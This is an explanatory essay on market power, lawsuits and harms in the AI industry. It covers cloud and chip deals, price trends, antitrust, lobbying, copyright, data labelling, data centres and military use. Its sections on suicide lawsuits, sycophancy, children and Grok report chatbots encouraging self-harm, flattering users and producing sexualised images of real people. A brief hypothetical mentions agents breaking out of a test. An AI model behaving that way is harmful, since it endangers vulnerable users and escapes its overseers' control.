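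The leading models are much closer together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the voters' ratings on Chatbot Arena. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual formula for such ratings, a gap of d points means:

chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 22 points, Anthropic would win only 53% of the votes against OpenAI. DeepSeek, 79 points behind Anthropic, would still win about 39% against it. Votes are a poor measure of how well a model does difficult work, as the findings on leaderboards showed, but a customer who only wants help with letters has at least half a dozen good suppliers.

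Applications are harder to compare because a coding tool and a chatbot for teenagers do not compete for the same customers. In early 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app. Those figures show size but not market power, since many people use both and can switch quickly.

### Investors who are also suppliers

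The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

The agreements required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which the FTC's staff call "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend $3 billion of it on the company's computers, and that running those computers costs $1.5 billion:

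real outlay = 4 − 3 + 1.5 = $2.5 billion

The cloud company gets $4 billion in shares for $2.5 billion, and also reports $3 billion in sales. An investor without a cloud business cannot match that offer. The developer gets, often at a discount, computers it would have had to buy anyway. The deal can therefore suit both sides and still make it harder for other investors and cloud companies to compete.

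The staff worried that the cloud companies might give their partners priority over other developers when computers are scarce. They also worried that contracts and technical differences might make it hard for those partners to change supplier, and that the cloud companies could see their partners' finances, customer numbers and methods and use them to build competing products.

The report raised these as possibilities and did not find that anyone had broken the law. It relies mostly on documents from before October 2024, and some of the ties have since loosened. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI now also rents computers from Oracle and CoreWeave. Two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented in part, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance under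 the new administration uncertain.

Regulators in Britain and the European Union have not stopped the deals either. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. It then decided that none of the three partnerships in the FTC's report qualified for a full merger investigation. It concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI but had not gained control of it, and the European Commission reached a similar view. These decisions don't show whether the partnerships are harmful, because regulators applying merger law assess whether one company has gained control or influence over another, and a supplier can have a great deal of leverage without either.

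Chip makers also finance their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips, and by the following February it had agreed to invest $30 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips.

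Such financing can keep a customer loyal to the dominant supplier, but a smaller supplier can also use it to win customers. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, did this in October 2025 to break into Nvidia's market. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and other conditions were met. Critics of a deal should therefore ask whether the customer is still free to buy elsewhere.

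### Exclusive deals and bundling

Companies can shut out rivals by buying exclusive access to something the rivals need, but a high price can exclude a start-up almost as well. AI developers need data, and Google has reportedly paid the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year to use its posts. The deal was not exclusive, and OpenAI signed its own a few months later. But when Reddit then blocked search engines without an agreement, the smaller ones lost access.

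In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive contracts for both search and the Gemini app, so that Google could not use the same method with chatbots. Google has appealed.

Bundling means selling products together so that customers who need one have to take the other. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Google, which added AI features to its office software for businesses in 2025 and raised the price. Microsoft did much the same for households. In Australia, it raised the yearly price of one plan by 45% when it added its Copilot assistant. The country's consumer regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft hid from about 2.7 million customers the option to keep their old plan at the old price. Microsoft apologised and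 offered refunds.

Microsoft's price rise is good evidence of market power in office software, because a family with years of documents in Word is unlikely to leave over an assistant it did not ask for. The price rise is much weaker evidence of power in AI, since Microsoft might not have sold many copies of Copilot separately at that price.

Meta's use of WhatsApp may be a clearer case of exclusion. Meta changed its rules to stop other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business tools, while keeping its own assistant in the app. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta said the chatbots strained a system built for other purposes, but that would not explain why rivals couldn't pay for the extra load.

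### Falling prices and changing leaders

The best evidence of competition is the price of a given level of performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% each quarter:

share of the cost left after a year = 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.079

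That is roughly a 13-fold fall each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, and cites other studies whose estimates range from about three to 1,000, depending on the test and the level of performance. All of these estimates are hard to reconcile with a cartel that keeps prices up.

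The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the leading company can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, companies have some market power over their newest models, but only briefly. A hospital that needs the best model today pays the premium, but it would pay very little for the same performance if it could wait a year.

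Low prices may not last if investors are paying for them. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that AI companies have been losing money while they improve the technology, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. A company with rich backers could sell below cost until its rivals gave up, then raise prices. Open-weight models would make that harder, because anyone with enough computers can keep selling access to one after its developer has closed.

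Open-weight models are usually a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights in November, and the gap grows each day until a better open model appears. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer gap of six to seven months for hacking ability.

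Raschka notes that these comparisons use models that the public can buy. The companies may have had better ones in private. That matters more for power than for prices, because a company that keeps its strongest model to itself can use it to do research that no customer can, even if its older models face plenty of competition.

People are using open models for serious work too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The months differ, and a token from a small model costs much less than one from a large model, so the figures don't show how the two companies' revenues compare. But Fireworks plainly has many customers who could have gone to OpenAI.

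The lead also changes hands. Epoch AI reports that Google took first place on its main index on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 16 days later. Globaia, a website that charts the index, counts 12 changes of leader since March 2023, or about one every four months. This rivalry keeps all the companies under pressure, but customers gain less from it if they need computers that the same companies own.

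### How can prices fall while a few companies control the chips?

The price of an answer depends on two things:

price of an answer = computation needed × price of each unit of computation

Developers have found ways to reach the same score with far less computation. Chips have improved more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, which is 1.3 times a year. If the total price falls 13-fold, something else must account for most of it:

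13 ÷ 1.3 = 10 times a year

That tenfold fall comes from smaller models, better software and tougher competition between sellers. Nvidia can keep a large profit on every chip while it happens. Suppose an answer costs $1, of which 40 cents is the chip maker's profit. If developers cut the computation by nine-tenths, the answer costs 10 cents and the chip maker's profit is 4 cents, which is still 40% of the price. Its total profit rises if people ask more than ten times as many questions.

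Falling prices therefore show that companies compete to sell models, but not that those companies could buy chips from many suppliers. A critic of Nvidia has to show that prices would have fallen faster with more competition, and Nvidia's profit margin is a good place to start.

Open weights do not solve this problem, because people need chips to run the models. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own computers. This helped Moonshot reach customers it could not serve itself, but it also brought business to the owners of those computers.

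That may be why some of the largest suppliers like open models. Olson names Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters of open models, and Amazon made the leading American one. If good models are nearly free, customers have more to spend on chips and cloud services. Open models reduce the power of OpenAI and Anthropic but could increase the power of those two companies' suppliers.

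Governments could also remove this competition by banning open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated such a ban during the summer and decided against it.

### Is it illegal to agree to slow down?

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower AI progress, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They hope to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the United States. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the statement that employees of the companies signed in July.

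They object to the "shortcut" of rivals restraining each other by private agreement. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

American law gives the critics some support. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap work might be dangerous. The court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for safety. If OpenAI and Anthropic had secretly agreed not to release new models before a certain date, their good intentions would probably not be a legal defense.

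The subscribers would find it difficult to prove an agreement. Amodei published a proposal and the other leaders praised it on the same day. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that such a case needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. The leaders' public praise is some evidence, but none of them promised a particular delay that day. The subscribers may point to 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model and OpenAI announced a similar step within hours. They would still need evidence that the companies coordinated these steps and that customers got a worse product as a result.

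Amodei saw the legal risk and, in his September essay, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use an exemption to collude against competitors.

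Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on what the companies want to discuss. If one company learns that its agents can break out of a test, it should be able to warn the others the same day. If companies also discuss release dates or prices, customers need protection. American regulators faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2014 they published guidance that companies could usually share information about attacks without breaking competition law, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for such sharing. Neither the guidance nor the exemption let companies agree on how fast to develop their products. A waiver for safety warnings could follow the same model, but a government should set and enforce any agreement on pace as a public rule.

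### Lobbying and elections

The frontier start-ups spend less on lobbying than their reputation suggests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal lobbying spending, compared with more than $26 million for Meta, which also lobbies on social media, privacy and child safety. But these figures leave out most of what companies spend on advertising, research grants and state politics, so they understate the companies' influence.

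The companies do not all want the same laws:

| Proposal | What it would do | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Make large developers guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs; Musk supported it |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 (removed by the Senate, 99 to 1) | Stop states from enforcing most of their own rules on AI | Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly lobbied for it; Amodei opposed it |
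| California's SB 53, 2025 (passed) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and follow them | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |

Critics who say that "the AI companies" wrote the rules should therefore name the company and the bill. The Senate vote also shows that some of the richest companies in the world can lose almost completely. Critics have a better case with SB 1047, which would have imposed stricter duties than SB 53. The governor vetoed it after several of the companies it would have restrained campaigned against it, although some academics and members of Congress opposed it too.

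Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light national rules instead of state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

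Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked him over his former employer's work for immigration enforcement and had little to do with AI rules, so voters could not tell from it why the donors opposed him. Other legislators could still infer the reason, and one considering a similar bill might drop it to avoid the same treatment, whether or not Bores won.

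Anthropic's donation deserves the same scrutiny. A voter may agree with the cause and still object to a company spending $20 million to help choose the people who will regulate it. Any limits on this spending would need to apply to both sides, and American courts have struck down many such limits as restrictions on free speech.

Their money has also not protected the companies from the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had to go to court. The government can pressure a frontier company in ways no customer can, because it buys software, controls chip exports and can open investigations.

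### Legal pressure on critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small nonprofit Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had supported SB 53 and had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, which later accused the company of violating SB 53.

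OpenAI answered that it wanted to know whether Musk, a competitor who was suing it, was secretly paying its critics. It was fair to ask Encode this, since Encode had joined the argument in court. But OpenAI would learn very little about who paid Encode from messages with legislators about SB 53, though it would learn a lot about its opponents' plans. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

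A large company can send a subpoena like this at little cost. A judge can narrow the demand, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff must first find and pay a lawyer to argue for that, even if it has nothing to hide.

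## Who is harmed by how the systems are built and used?

Five groups have serious complaints about how companies build and use AI systems: users, authors, the workers who label data, the neighbours of data centres and people affected by military use. Complaints about harm to users include lawsuits against OpenAI by people who say that ChatGPT harmed them or killed a relative.

All of their complaints pass the replacement test. A family in Memphis can object to exhaust fumes from a data centre whatever the owner calls the software inside. But the complaints don't all concern the frontier companies equally.

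| Group | Main complaint | Whose conduct it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Chatbots encourage self-harm or delusions; image tools undress real people | Frontier companies and makers of companion chatbots |
| Authors | Developers copied their books without permission | Frontier companies and other AI developers |
| Data workers | Low pay and distressing material | The technology industry and its contractors |
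| Neighbours of data centres | Higher bills, water use and polluted air | Cloud companies and utilities, and xAI in Memphis |
| People affected by military use | Surveillance and mistaken attacks | Governments, and the companies that supply them |

### Suicide and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a farewell note.

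The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Some are strict liability claims, which require the parents to prove that OpenAI's product was defective and caused harm, but not that the company was careless. They do have to prove carelessness for the negligence claims.

The parents' best evidence may be OpenAI's own records. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the family's counts: Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If these figures are right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have noticed.

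OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company also argued that he bypassed the safeguards by saying he was inventing a character, and that he broke its terms of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

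Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. Adam's earlier illness doesn't settle the case, because in California a defect has to be a substantial factor in a death, not the only cause. OpenAI would have a good defence if he would have died anyway. Its weakest argument is the one about terms of use, since the company knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that people in a crisis don't keep to a contract.

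Other families soon sued. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Later suits include one from a mother whose daughter used ChatGPT on the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced another over the death of a 15-year-old.

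Some cases are about harm to other people, and there the dispute is mostly over what OpenAI could have known:

- **A murder in Connecticut.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his delusion that she was spying on him. Both of their estates are suing.
- **A university shooting.** A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
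- **An alleged stalker.** A woman says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI says it suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued, while her lawyer says that it had refused to act for months. A judge ordered the account to stay blocked and told OpenAI to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

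The alleged stalker's victim has an advantage over the woman suing over the shooting because she can identify a specific account that OpenAI could have closed.

In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A schedule written for one patient is much closer to a doctor's instructions than a medicine leaflet is.

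In the reported rulings, judges have mostly decided whether and where cases can proceed, not whether ChatGPT caused a death. In April 2026 a federal judge let Soelberg's estate continue its case alongside the one in state court, and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", according to Courthouse News. The most important early ruling came in a case against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company whose founders had moved to Google. Megan Garcia sued both companies after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties settled, so no jury decided who was responsible. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

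Lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent:

800 million users × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

Any product with 800 million users will reach many people who are already in distress, so their presence among ChatGPT's users is not evidence that it makes people suicidal. But even a small failure rate would affect many of them. If ChatGPT answered just 1% of them dangerously, that would be 12,000 people a week.

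Since Adam's death, OpenAI has introduced parental controls, in September 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. The company also asked people to reserve judgement until the courts have the facts. That is fair about what caused each death, but the public can ask how often the new safeguards work before the courts rule.

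### Chatbots that flatter

Plaintiffs in several of these suits blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them whether or not they are right. Sycophancy is a known result of training on people's ratings of answers. If people rate agreeable answers more highly, the model becomes more agreeable.

OpenAI documented an example itself. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the scores looked good.

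Other companies' models flatter users too. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported that year that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated the flattering answers as better, so a company that gives customers the answers they prefer may make their judgement worse.

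This is good evidence that flattery affects ordinary quarrels, but weaker evidence about psychosis or suicide, because researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot will cause a crisis.

### Children

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, mainly for deception. They say it told parents its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and simulated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

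The eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages, so their lawsuits are not eight independent findings. Unlike the Raines, a state can win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because a deception case requires showing only that OpenAI made a misleading statement about safety.

Google faces a similar complaint about a product that a child didn't choose. Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026) reports on the case, in which the girl is called Emma. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), her lawyers' account, alleges that a Gemini chatbot appeared in the search engine on her school laptop in December 2025, and that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. It also alleges that the chatbot told her she had several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide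 and coached her to hide her distress, while neither her school nor her parents got an alert. If the allegations are true, the school also has to explain why it gave a 13-year-old a laptop with the chatbot switched on.

In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistaken and removed them. Because staff had written and approved the rules, critics can cite the policy itself rather than infer it from a few bad chats.

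Companies outside AI also face complaints about harm to children. Meta settled with dozens of states in August 2026 over its social media products, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), and Bernard and Hendrix note that the OpenAI suits closely follow the model of the social media cases. A California law on companion chatbots, which Emma's lawyers also cite, took effect in 2026.

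### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often underneath the woman's own photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't check how many of the people were real, so the number of victims is uncertain.

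X limited the feature to paying users in January and then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

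The users who made the requests share the blame, but they needed a tool that would comply and a site that would publish the result, and the same company ran both. Wired had found in December that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make bikini pictures of real women. Those companies' filters had the same kind of gap, though the companies didn't automatically post the pictures under the victims' photographs.

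### How training copies a book

A developer may copy a book several times, and courts have treated the copies differently:

1. It obtains the text, by buying and scanning the book, collecting it from a website or downloading it from a pirate library.
2. It stores the file, sometimes permanently.
3. It makes working copies, cuts them into tokens and trains the model to predict each one.
4. The trained weights may retain some passages. Researchers found in 2025 that one Llama model could reproduce 50-token extracts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time.
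5. The finished model may print a passage or a close imitation for a user.

Companies defend the copying as fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original.

The best-documented case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, and he sent that part of the case to trial.

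Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion that September without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge gave preliminary approval. The agreement covers about 482,000 books, because many of the seven million files were duplicates or books without the right copyright registration:

$1.5 billion ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,100 per book, before lawyers' fees

American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful. A jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion, which explains why Anthropic would pay so much even after winning on the training claim. The settlement is good evidence that Anthropic feared the piracy claim, but it didn't establish that companies must pay to train on books they have bought.

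Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors who sued had not produced evidence that Llama harmed their sales. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had compared that worry to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will compete with authors. Chhabria's argument is more convincing because a model can produce far more books than schoolchildren could, but authors still need to show that such books take their readers.

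In February 2025 a third judge had rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing search tool. Ross wasn't a frontier company and its tool didn't generate text, so the ruling helps authors most when a model directly replaces the work it copied.

Claims about output have also advanced. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's answers infringe their books, relying on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025)). The authors must still prove their claim. Smith explains in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* that the case combines lawsuits from several places, and that OpenAI had objected to new allegations the authors added when the lawsuits were merged.

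The companies have also won on some points. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. According to Sookman, Stein ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring the file doesn't break the American law against getting round digital locks, because the file doesn't block access. However, Stein let the publisher Ziff Davis continue with other claims, including that OpenAI deliberately removed copyright notices.

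In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, despite OpenAI's objection that this invaded its users' privacy. Authors and newspapers can use the logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their work for ordinary users. This matters because OpenAI has accused the New York Times of using unusual prompts to produce its examples.

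Courts elsewhere disagree about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of the works used to train it. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A company could therefore face different rules for the same model in Britain and Germany, although the two cases concerned different kinds of work and evidence.

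### The people who label the data

Workers label harmful text so that developers can build filters. They also compare chatbots' answers and write example answers for the chatbots. TIME published the best-known investigation of this work in January 2023. It found that OpenAI had hired an outsourcing company, Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder, torture and suicide so that ChatGPT would learn to avoid such material.

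Sama paid the workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, while OpenAI's contract with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers told TIME that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and one described recurring visions after reading about the abuse of a child. Sama said that workers read 70 passages a shift and could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also had to cover managers and other costs. OpenAI said the work was necessary to make its products safer and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care.

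Both companies can partly defend themselves. Somebody has to label violent text for a filter to recognise it, and the lowest pay was only a little below the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. But OpenAI chose the contractor and the task, and it could have written a minimum wage and a daily reading limit into the contract.

The most important court decision concerns social media. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts for outsourcing companies could sue Meta in Kenya. It did not find Meta liable. A doctor later reported diagnosing more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. AI companies also use workers hired through contractors, and a company that directs the work may not be able to avoid a local court by pointing to its contractor.

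The work has also changed since the TIME investigation. Developers now want doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check answers to difficult questions. Mercor, a start-up that recruits them, said in 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. Its contractors have little in common with Kenyan moderators except insecure work, so critics should say which workers they mean.

### Electricity, water and air near data centres

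People who read that a chatbot's answer uses a few drops of water and people who live next to a data centre can both be right about its effects. (The mistaken figures that some critics use come under "How can a critic make the strongest case?")

| Scale | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|
| One typical Gemini text prompt, Google's estimate, 2025 | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 millilitres at the data centre |
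| One large site | About 0.9 terawatt-hours a year for 100 megawatts of constant use | Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, used over a quarter of the city's water in 2021 |
| All US data centres, 2023 | 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of the country's electricity | 66 billion litres on site, and roughly 800 billion at power stations |

The national figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and cover every data centre, including those that mainly store files or stream video. The Oregon figure predates ChatGPT's release.

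A query looks small because it is a tiny share of the total. In June 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, and OpenAI said the next month that it received about 2.5 billion prompts a day:

2.5 billion × 0.34 watt-hours = 850 megawatt-hours a day

850 ÷ 24 ≈ 35 megawatts

That is about a third of the constant use of one 100-megawatt site, so someone who gives up ChatGPT to save electricity will save very little. But these figures describe ordinary text questions in 2025. They leave out training, and an agent that works for hours on one request uses far more electricity. They also don't show whether the city of The Dalles has enough water, because a national average dilutes the effect of one site by including places that have no data centre.

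Electricity prices affect a region. In the area covered by PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., utilities pay power stations in advance to be available. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year from June 2025, or 63% of the total:

$9.3 billion ÷ 67 million people ≈ $140 per person

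Businesses pay some of that, so a household's bill rises by less than this suggests. Much of the cost came from forecasts of data centres not yet built.

Data centres don't always raise electricity bills. A study by the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. This can hold prices down if the grid has spare capacity. When a utility has to build power stations and lines for a new data centre, other customers may pay for them, especially if the data centre closes early or never opens.

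Regulators in Ohio dealt with this in July 2025 by requiring large new data centres served by one utility to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. In early 2026 Anthropic promised to cover price rises caused by its data centres, and Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the power they need. The Ohio rule is better protection than a pledge because the utility can enforce it.

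The best-documented complaint about air pollution is against xAI. It built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry, and ran it partly on gas turbines without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines and estimated they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. xAI and local officials said that temporary turbines didn't need a permit in their first year. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that large turbines like these need permits even if they are portable.

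People still dispute how much the turbines harmed anyone's health. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they didn't measure ozone, which forms smog. Even without proof of illness, residents can object that xAI ran the turbines before it got the permit. Other companies have built large data centres without doing this, so the complaint applies to xAI more than to the industry.

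### Military use

Several companies have loosened their restrictions on military work. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies, and in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies argue that democracies need the best technology to defend themselves, which is a serious argument for supplying an army but doesn't settle which uses a supplier should refuse.

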